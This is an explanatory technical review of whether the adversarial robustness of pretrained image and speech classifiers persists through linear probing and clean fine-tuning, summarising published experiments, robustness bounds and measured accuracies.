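# Whether the robustness of pretrained models survives fine-tuning

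## What robustness means and what fine-tuning changes

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause an error. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a new and usually smaller task. Few developers train a large network from scratch, and most instead fine-tune a pretrained network, which somebody else has already trained on a broad dataset. If that network resisted altered inputs, or if its makers proved that it did, developers need to know how much of the resistance remains after fine-tuning. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the definitions below come from that field.

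### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that a model misclassifies. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a pig. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, outputs "airliner" when the photograph is given a change too faint to see.

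Robustness only makes sense with a limit on the change to the image, since an unlimited change could replace a pig with an airliner. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and the size of the change is measured with a norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. In the ℓ2 norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and in the ℓ1 norm the sum of all the absolute changes. Researchers usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes. For ImageNet it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞.

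A budget in one norm does not convert well into a budget in another. A CIFAR image holds 3,072 colour values, and changing every one of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, a model that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 on a CIFAR image is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet models, the same ℓ2 budget guarantees resistance only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about a third of one brightness step. Comparing a model's robustness before and after fine-tuning is therefore meaningful only if the norm and the budget stay fixed. Croce and colleagues add that resistance to small changes of this kind is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

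### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a network robust is to train it on adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that goal with a min-max problem:

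min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. Training is the outer minimum, and it looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

Solving the inner problem exactly takes too much computation for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the permitted region, the attack moves it to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD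 from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images and takes more computing time. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.01% of unperturbed test images correctly and none under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry's adversarially trained network classified 87.25% correctly without the attack and 45.84% under it. Adversarial training takes longer because every training step includes an attack of several steps. With the usual ten, fine-tuning takes about ten times as long, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025).

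### Measured and proved robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

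In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all cases but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. One cause of such overestimates is rounding. If a classifier's scores are very large, its confidence in the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the scores by a constant lets the attack work again without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Further training can change the scale of a model's scores, so anyone who measures robustness before and after fine-tuning with a single PGD attack could mistake this rounding effect for a real gain.

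Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and one that uses no gradients. It remains the accepted test, as *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms in a comparison built on RobustBench's results. Good scores on it are well below 100%. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten models from the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 as a test bed, and their robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255.

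Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a given network, input, correct label and budget, a verification procedure tries to prove that the correct class scores higher than every other class for every input within the budget. If it succeeds, no attack within that budget, known or unknown, can change the answer. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof succeeds, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If a model classifies 50% of inputs correctly under AutoAttack and 30% are certified for the same budget, its true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%.

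Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe many kinds of certificate, of which three matter most here.

- Bound propagation pushes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, with its given weights, and computes limits on what each neuron can output.
- A Lipschitz bound limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the input, so that a large enough lead for the correct class is safe.
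- Randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and derives a radius from how lopsided the vote is.

Exact verification is NP-complete, so in practice its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a cautious bound, which fails to certify some inputs that are safe. In the survey's comparison, only smoothing produced useful certificates for networks of ImageNet size, and only for ℓ2 changes, not ℓ∞ ones. These certificates have a small stated probability of error and apply to the voting classifier, not to a single run of the underlying network.

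### Backbone, head and the ways to adapt them

An image classifier is usually a head placed after a backbone:

f(x) = W g(x)

The backbone g, also called the encoder, turns an image into a vector of features. The head W is a matrix with one row per class, and multiplying it by the features gives one score per class. (Most heads also add a constant to each score, which the formula leaves out.) In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with about 25 million weights, g outputs 2,048 features. A new head for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 therefore has about 205,000 weights, under 1% of the total.

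Linear probing trains a new W and freezes g, though g may not be completely frozen in practice. Salman and colleagues froze the backbone's weights in their experiments but not its batch statistics, the running averages that some layers use to rescale their inputs. Because those averages could change, g was no longer exactly the same function, which matters a great deal for a proof, though hardly at all for an accuracy figure.

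Full fine-tuning trains W and every weight in g. It starts from the pretrained values, but nothing obliges the weights to stay near them.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls in between, training only a small number of weights. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compares five such methods on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Among these, BitFit trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs, and adapters are small trainable modules inserted between existing layers. LoRA freezes a weight matrix M₀ and adds a correction to it, so that the layer computes with M₀ + αAB, where A and B are thin matrices with few entries and α sets the size of the correction. Training so few weights can still change g, because a correction in an early layer alters the input of every later one. *Adversarial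 Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) describes a variant that leaves g unchanged by applying LoRA only to a projection layer after the encoder.

Any of the methods above can be used with either clean or adversarial data. Clean fine-tuning trains on ordinary examples, while adversarial fine-tuning applies the min-max recipe to the new task. If a model is robust on its new task after clean fine-tuning from a robust backbone, the robustness must have come largely from that backbone, so it can be called inherited.

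Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all widely used public models had ordinary, non-robust pretraining, whereas most earlier work on adversarial fine-tuning assumed a robust pretrained model.

### Four meanings of "survives"

Researchers who ask whether robustness survives fine-tuning may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ for the same model.

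Strictly speaking, a certificate for the original weights does not hold for the new ones. A certificate is a theorem about one function, and the procedures that Li, Xie and Li survey take the network's exact weights as an input. This applies to linear probing too, since changing W changes f. The adapted model may well be as robust as the original, but proving it requires running the verifier again, with no assurance of a similar result. A proved limit on how far g's output can move still holds if g stays exactly the same.

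Shafahi and colleagues tested whether a robust model stays robust on its original task after retraining. They divided robust CIFAR classifiers into 17 blocks, reset the last few, retrained those on clean images from the same dataset, and attacked the resulting models. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained only the final blocks but dropped suddenly when they retrained earlier ones too. Few people who adapt a model care about its original task, but this test helps identify why robustness falls. Because the task is the same before and after, a drop in robust accuracy must come from the retraining, not from a harder dataset.

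Most studies test whether the adapted model is robust on its new task, which is what a user wants to know. Their results need careful reading because they start from different kinds of pretrained model and assume different attackers. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned models on test images from five downstream datasets, but the backbone had ordinary pretraining, so their figures show how robustness changes during fine-tuning, not whether a robust backbone stays robust. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who builds adversarial examples from the public encoder and hopes they also work on models built from it. This attacker is weaker than the one in RobustBench, who knows every weight of the final model. The verdict may also depend on whether the adapted model is compared with its parent, whose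 robust accuracy was measured on a different task with a different number of classes, or with a model trained adversarially on the new task from scratch.

A backbone that loses its robustness under clean fine-tuning could still be a good starting point for adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 backbones on six datasets, all with adversarial fine-tuning. Robust pretraining clearly did best when compute was limited, but with 50 epochs (passes over the training data) and all weights trainable, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. These results suggest that robust pretraining helps partly by saving training time, and that a long enough training run can erase its advantage.

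### Better clean accuracy is a separate finding

Salman and colleagues, who are often cited in discussions of robust transfer, studied whether robust backbones give better clean accuracy on new tasks. They did not set out to measure how robust the adapted models were.

Adversarially trained backbones generally transferred better than standard ones in these experiments, even though adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. A ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 scored 62.83% on ImageNet, compared with 75.80% under standard training. With a new linear head on frozen weights, the best robust backbone had higher average accuracy than the standard one on each of 12 image datasets. It scored 95.50% against 81.29% on CIFAR-10, but led by only 0.06 points on a dataset of textures. The gaps shrank with full fine-tuning. Robust backbones were ahead on nine datasets, level on one and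 marginally behind on two, and the CIFAR-10 scores were 98.70% for robust and 97.72% for standard.

Salman and colleagues found the best robust backbone for each dataset by searching over budgets. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the others. They suspect that a backbone that ignores small differences does worse on datasets with fine distinctions between classes. They found some support for this when they shrank all the images to CIFAR size and the best budgets became much more alike. A user who picks a robust backbone without such a search may not see the gain.

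Shafahi and colleagues had found instead that ordinary backbones transferred with better clean accuracy than robust ones. With a new head for CIFAR-10 on an ordinary ResNet-50, Shafahi and colleagues reached 90.49%, while Salman and colleagues reached 78.16%. Their robust backbones, trained at similar ℓ∞ budgets, scored 88.33% and 93.35% respectively. The 12-point gap between two versions of the same ordinary baseline suggests that details of the training set-up account for a good part of the disagreement.

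## Training a new head on a frozen robust backbone

The simplest way to adapt a robust model is linear probing, which trains a new head W on a frozen backbone g. The head receives only the features g(x), so an attacker who alters the image can change the answer only by changing those features. If the backbone has learned to produce features that barely change when an image changes slightly, it may well do the same for images of classes it has never seen. Shafahi and colleagues speculate that a robust backbone filters out irrelevant parts of an image. Salman and colleagues showed that one can roughly reconstruct an image from its robust features by searching for another input with similar features, which suggests that those features reflect what is visible in the image.

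The head also affects robustness, because its weights set the boundaries between classes. A small change in the features can change the predicted class only if the features are close to a boundary.

### Feature movement and margin

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this into a condition on a single input. Let f(x)_j be the score of class j, W_j the row of W that produces it, and y the class the model predicts for x. The prediction stays y for every change δ within the budget ε if

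max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of [f(x)_y − f(x)_j] / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

The left side is the greatest Euclidean distance the attacker can move the features. The right side is the normalised margin. Dividing the predicted class's lead over class j by ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ gives the distance from g(x) to the boundary between the two classes. The attacker's budget can be in any norm.

The proof is short. After the attack, the lead of y over j is the old lead plus (W_y − W_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. The attack can therefore reduce the lead by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ times the feature movement. If the condition holds, this is less than the old lead for every j, and y stays ahead. (Nern and colleagues also allow the two sides to be equal, which leaves room for a tie.)

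The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an input that fails it may still be robust. It also concerns only whether the prediction changes, so a wrong prediction can meet it too.

Reducing feature movement is not enough, because a backbone that gave every image the same features would have no movement but also no margin. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, ran into a milder version of this problem. They trained speech backbones to keep their features stable under attack, froze them, and then trained heads on clean recordings for four tasks. The attacker could add noise with up to about 3% of the recording's Euclidean length. On the Wav2Vec2 backbone, one version of the training cut feature movement by 93.2% relative to the ordinary backbone, but robust accuracy rose by only 13.5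 points on average and clean accuracy fell by 20.8. Their preferred version cut movement by less, 81.8%, but raised robust accuracy by 43.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.1.

### A bound on the average loss

The other theorem of Nern and colleagues covers the average loss. Let L(f) be the average loss on clean inputs and L_adv(f) the average when the attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each input. For n inputs x₁, …, xₙ drawn independently from the task's distribution, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

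L_adv(f) − L(f) ≤ C₁ · N(W) · (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂ + C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

- C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the scores. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is 2 if the change in the scores means the largest change to any one of them.
- N(W) is the size of the head. For cross-entropy it is the length of the longest row, max ‖W_i‖₂. If the loss is Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm of the scores, it is the sum of all the row lengths, and for the ℓ2 norm it is the matrix norm ‖W‖₂.
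- C₂ is an upper limit on the loss. The term that contains it allows for the use of a sample instead of the whole distribution. With 10,000 inputs and ρ = 0.05, it is about 1.4% of C₂.

The proof for cross-entropy starts with a single input. An attack changes score i by W_i · (g(x + δ) − g(x)), which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at most ‖W_i‖₂ times the feature movement. So no score changes by more than N(W) times the movement, and the loss rises by at most C₁ times that amount. The bound uses the largest possible feature movement, so it still holds, though more loosely, when the attack that raises the loss most moves the features less. Averaging over the n inputs gives the first term. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality requires a fixed model, so the inputs should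 come from outside the head's training set.

The average in the first term depends on the backbone and the images, but not on the head or the labels. Nern and colleagues call it the adversarial sensitivity score:

AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

A developer can compute the backbone's robustness score on unlabelled images before training a head. The score depends on how far an allowed perturbation can move the backbone's features. Nern and colleagues searched for the largest movement with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which may miss it. Their scores are therefore estimates, and a proof would require a sound upper bound on the movement.

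The score has no absolute scale. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves every answer unchanged but makes the score ten times larger. The score is therefore most informative for comparing the same backbone on two sets of images.

### How much robustness carries over

Shafahi and colleagues measured inherited robustness by training new heads on clean images and attacking the resulting models with 20-step PGD. They compared these models with ones trained adversarially on the new task. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

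| Pretraining data → new task | Budget (ℓ∞) | New head on frozen robust backbone | Adversarial training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% / 17.70% | 87.25% / 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% / 11.63% | 59.87% / 22.76% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% / 22.66% | 82.00% / 53.11% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% / 15.21% | 59.90% / 29.54% |

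With ordinary backbones, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05% in these four transfers. The inherited robustness in the third column was about two-fifths to half of what adversarial training on the new task achieved. The ImageNet backbone gave better clean accuracy than adversarial training on the new task, but the CIFAR backbones gave much worse.

Shafahi and colleagues observe that the ImageNet model itself had a robust accuracy of about 27%, and that the CIFAR-10 model kept most of it. That comparison favors the CIFAR-10 model, which chooses among ten classes instead of 1,000. The ImageNet model classified 59.05% of clean images correctly, so nearly half of its correct answers remained correct under attack, compared with only about a quarter for the CIFAR-10 model.

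Shafahi and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and trained a robust backbone on one set. A new head for the same 50 classes had a robust accuracy of 25.16%, and a head for the other 50 had 15.86%. Both sets of images come from the same collection, so the unfamiliar classes alone reduced robust accuracy by over a third. Shafahi and colleagues average the two results and conclude that transfer matches adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100, but this comparison favors transfer because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100.

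The comparison also depends on how much data the new task has. When Shafahi and colleagues kept only a few training images per class, a head trained on clean images on top of the frozen ImageNet backbone had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the most robust models, though it took about three times as long.

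More robust backbones seem to pass on more robustness. Nern and colleagues repeated the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a newer robust backbone, again using 20-step PGD at the same perturbation budget. They obtained 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 17.70% for Shafahi and colleagues, with almost the same clean accuracy. The newer backbone was also about twice as robust on CIFAR-100 itself, with 46.8% robust accuracy after its head was retrained.

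Wünsch (2026) provides some minor evidence in a Leiden University bachelor thesis, *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, which reports that adapted models retain about 66% of the source model's robustness. He measured robustness as the median size of the smallest change PGD needed to cause an error, counting only images the model classified correctly without an attack. For one network moved from handwritten digits to a larger set of handwritten characters, the figure of about two-thirds came from retraining five layers. Retraining only the last layer retained just under half. His measure can also make a poor classifier look robust. One network moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 kept all its robustness with a new last layer, but classified only 10.5% of clean images correctly.

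### Using the sensitivity score to predict transfer

Nern and colleagues tested their theory on two robust backbones, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets). The last column is the share of test images that met the condition on movement and margin.

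| Backbone and ℓ∞ budget | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Meets condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
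| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

On their own pretraining data, the CIFAR-100 backbone scored 1.0 and the ImageNet backbone 1.27. Where the score on the new task was at most about twice as high, much of the robustness carried over. The ImageNet backbone scored 12 times higher on CIFAR-10 and 42 times higher on Fashion-MNIST, and it lost most or all of its robustness. This loss did not show in clean accuracy. The head for Fashion-MNIST classified 87% of clean images correctly but none under attack. The 85.3% on Intel Image was measured against an attacker with only an eighth of the budget, so it is not evidence that the ImageNet backbone is the better of the two.

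Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to distribution shift, meaning differences between the new images and those used in pretraining. They tested this by adding noise or blur to CIFAR-100 images and training new heads on the altered images. With the strongest zoom blur, the score rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. Noise had a similar but smaller effect.

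Image size explains part of the failure on CIFAR-10. Nern and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 256 pixels a side to suit the ImageNet backbone, which gives the attacker 64 pixels to adjust for every original one. Enlarging them to only 128 pixels raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. The sensitivity score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, so a high score can indicate poor robustness but can't be used to predict a particular robust accuracy.

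Details like these may also explain why Shafahi and colleagues had more success with the same transfer. Their CIFAR-10 model used a different ImageNet backbone and kept 22.66% robust accuracy at a budget five times larger. One failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a robust backbone cannot work for a given task.

In theory, robustness can carry over fully to new tasks from the same family as the pretraining tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer that learns a new task from clean examples in its input, with all its weights fixed. After adversarial pretraining, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robustness on unseen tasks. The proof assumes data in Gaussian clusters, which are far simpler than photographs.

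The score is useful only while the backbone stays frozen, and Nern and colleagues found that it did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning.

### How loose the theorems are

In these tests, every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but many robust images did not meet it. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 42.2% of images were robust, but only 13.4% met the condition. A repeat of the test in the paper's appendix gives 11.3%, so these shares are approximate. The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes both that the attacker moves the features as far as possible and that the movement points straight at the nearest boundary. Features have hundreds of dimensions, and the largest movement need not point that way.

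The bound on the loss is looser still. For the same transfer, the head's longest row had length 4.4, so the bound allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 is almost useless for predicting how well the model will perform under attack. The sensitivity score is more useful for comparing tasks than as part of a guarantee.

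The score does separate robust backbones from ordinary ones. Nern and colleagues trained small networks to recognise the orientation of simple drawn shapes, then trained new heads on them for tasks such as judging position and size. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the score was 2.29 for the adversarially trained backbone, 23.80 for the ordinary one and 29.25 for one with random weights. Losses under attack also rose far less with the robust backbone.

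### Smaller weights and wider margins

Because N(W) appears in the bound, Nern and colleagues tried penalising large weights when training the head. On CIFAR-10, with the CIFAR-100 backbone, the length of the longest row fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. They cite this as a reason to regularise the head.

The rise in loss can shrink without any fewer images being misclassified. Halving every weight in the head halves all the scores and usually shrinks the rise in loss, but every prediction stays the same. The normalised margin also stays the same, because its numerator and denominator both halve. Nern and colleagues report losses for the penalised heads but not robust accuracy, so it remains unclear whether the penalty made any predictions more robust.

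Mousavi and colleagues instead trained the head to increase the normalised margin directly, again using only clean recordings. Averaged over three backbones and four tasks, this added 4.0 points of robust accuracy and cost 1.1 points of clean accuracy. For keyword recognition with Wav2Vec2, robust accuracy rose in steps:

- 5.5% with the ordinary backbone
- 62.2% with the stabilised backbone and a normally trained head
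- 67.4% with the wider margin
- 71.8% when the head trained on adversarial examples instead
- 82.9% when the whole network, starting from the ordinary backbone, trained on adversarial examples for this task

Most of the gain came from the backbone. A better head narrowed the remaining gap but did not close it.

### Deeper heads and partly robust networks

A linear head may be too simple for a difficult task. Shafahi and colleagues trained one on the frozen robust ImageNet backbone, and it reached 88.84% accuracy on its CIFAR-100 training images. They therefore tried adding hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each to the head. One hidden layer was enough to fit the training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images did not improve.

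Robust accuracy under PGD appeared to rise as the head grew deeper, even on an ordinary backbone, which should have had no robustness to pass on. On that backbone, it was 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.31% and 6.61% with one, two, three and five hidden layers. Because the deeper heads fitted the data so closely, Shafahi and colleagues suspected that vanishing gradients were stalling PGD. They switched to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the raw scores and avoids this problem. Robust accuracy on the ordinary backbone fell to 0.00%. On the robust backbone it persisted as the head grew deeper, so that robustness was not an artefact of the weak attack. The theorems of Nern and colleagues assume a linear head, so they do not cover these models.

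Replacing more of the network risks losing more robustness. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) combined early layers from an adversarially trained network with late layers from an ordinary one and tested the result with AutoAttack at 8/255. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 39.45% with all layers robust, 32.12% with the last four layers ordinary, and 16.6% with the last 12 ordinary. For a larger network on CIFAR-100, it fell from 20.32% to 4.68% and then to 0.07%. Some of this loss may have occurred because the two parts had not been trained to work together. When Craig and colleagues froze the early layers and trained the late ones adversarially, the networks regained their full robustness within nine epochs on average.

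Craig and colleagues also offer a theory of when robust early layers are enough. They call the early part of a network semirobust if some function of its output still agrees with the correct label, on average, under the worst allowed perturbation. Their theorem states that the later layers are then robust too, provided that neighbouring layers share enough information and certain other assumptions hold. One of these assumptions is that agreement with the correct label rises by at least 1 at each later layer, even under perturbation, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the outputs are labels of +1 and −1, this is impossible, because average agreement is already positive and cannot exceed 1. The measurements also give the theory little support, since the ordinary late layers often shared about as much information as the robust ones. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that shared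 information alone may not capture what matters.

A robust final layer is also not enough if the head uses other layers. In the speech models of Mousavi and colleagues, the head takes a weighted average of features from every layer, using weights learned for each task. When they stabilised only the last layer of Wav2Vec2, robust accuracy on keywords was 38.2%, compared with 62.2% when they stabilised all the layers. Anyone choosing a robust backbone therefore needs to know which of its outputs the robust pretraining covered.

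### Ordinary backbones pass on their weakness

A frozen backbone can also pass on a lack of robustness, because if small changes to an image cause large changes in its features, every head on it receives those changed features. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared heads on a frozen, ordinarily trained ImageNet backbone with networks trained from scratch on seven datasets. The attack was 10-step PGD with a very small ℓ∞ budget, apparently half of one brightness step. Accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 10.34% with the frozen backbones and from 28.24% to 99.92% with the networks trained from scratch. On a dataset of pet photographs, the pretrained backbone had higher clean accuracy than the network trained from scratch (86.45% versus 60.62%) but lower accuracy under attack (3.38% versus 40.23%).

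These figures overstate how robust the networks trained from scratch were. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, their accuracy fell to 5.61% on the pet photographs and from 57.33% to 18.61% on CIFAR-10. It stayed high, at 99.69%, only on an artificial dataset of printed letters. Ordinary training from scratch therefore gives little robustness on photographs, though an ordinary pretrained backbone often gives even less.

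Zhang and colleagues link the weakness to distribution shift, as Nern and colleagues do. Using the letters as inputs, they measured how far features move per unit of change in the image, and got 367.4 for the ImageNet backbone and 32.9 for one trained on the letters. The two backbones may scale their features differently, so the elevenfold gap is only a rough comparison, but it is consistent with the accuracy of the head on the ImageNet backbone, which classified 59.60% of clean letters correctly and none under attack.

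Attackers can also target a backbone that several models share. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes attacks that disturb the backbone's features without using information about the head. A single altered image could mislead both a classifier and a model that outlines objects when both used DINOv2, a popular vision backbone pretrained without labels. Attacks designed for one head worked best on that head and less well on others. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) likewise finds DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable" to attacks that ignore the downstream task. Keeping a new head secret therefore offers little protection if the backbone is public and not robust.

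## How fine-tuning on clean data erodes robustness

With linear probing, the new head can only use features that the backbone learned for another task, which often limits its accuracy. Developers who want higher accuracy usually train the backbone too, and most use ordinary images. Even brief fine-tuning on these images can remove most of the robustness that the backbone gained from adversarial pretraining.

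### What the clean loss leaves out

Clean fine-tuning minimises the average loss on unperturbed images. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers that loss, even if an attacker could reverse the feature with a tiny change to the image.

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, makes the effect easy to calculate. It multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Its margin is y times this sum, and the answer is correct if the margin is positive. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift every feature by ε in the harmful direction, so

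worst-case margin = y Σ wᵢxᵢ − ε Σ |wᵢ|

In a hypothetical example, one strong feature contributes 1 to the margin per unit of weight, 100 weak features each have a mean of only 0.05 in the direction of the correct class, and ε is 0.1. For simplicity, we treat every feature as equal to its mean.

- Before fine-tuning, the classifier has a weight of 1 on the strong feature and none on the others. Its clean margin is 1, and its worst-case margin is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
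- Fine-tuning then adds a weight of 0.5 to each weak feature. The clean margin rises to 1 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 3.5. The weights now add up to 51, so the attacker can subtract 5.1, and the worst-case margin falls to −1.6.

The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), drops from 0.31 to 0.03 on clean data but rises from 0.34 to 1.78 under attack. Someone tracking only the clean loss would see steady improvement and miss the drop in robustness.

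Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.05 to the clean margin but lets an attack subtract 0.1. The same trade-off applies to every feature whose mean is smaller than ε. Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack, so it would push these weights back to zero.

Fine-tuning could also lower the clean loss by increasing the strong feature's weight, which would do no harm if that feature were always right. But if it points to the wrong class on a few images, more weight on it raises the loss on those images, and only the weak features can correct them. With the weights above, such an image has a clean margin of −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, so the classifier now gets it right. Robust models make many errors on clean images, so fine-tuning has many opportunities to improve accuracy by relying on the weak features.

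### Which layers matter

In a deep network, the damage depends on which layers the training can change. Shafahi and colleagues saw a sudden drop in robust accuracy when they retrained robust CIFAR classifiers block by block. But when they retrained only the final fully connected layer and the batch normalisation before it, for 20,000 steps on clean images, robust accuracy was slightly higher than in the original models. They concluded that the robustness lies mainly in the deep features, and that training on top of those features preserves it.

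Some drop in robust accuracy was inevitable, because resetting all 17 blocks amounts to ordinary training from scratch, which gives 0% at this budget. But the drop was sudden rather than proportional to the number of blocks reset. Resetting blocks is also harsher than normal fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights instead of discarding them.

A smaller experiment on handwritten digits showed a similar drop. Wünsch describes an earlier thesis in which Baumann retrained robust networks layer by layer, starting from the last, until the size of the perturbation they could withstand fell sharply. A polynomial fitted to the number of retrained layers and parameters predicted where this would happen. When Baumann adapted a network to a larger set of handwritten characters, the predicted cut-off gave the best compromise between accuracy and robustness. However, networks with tanh activations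 unexpectedly became more robust when he retrained them completely.

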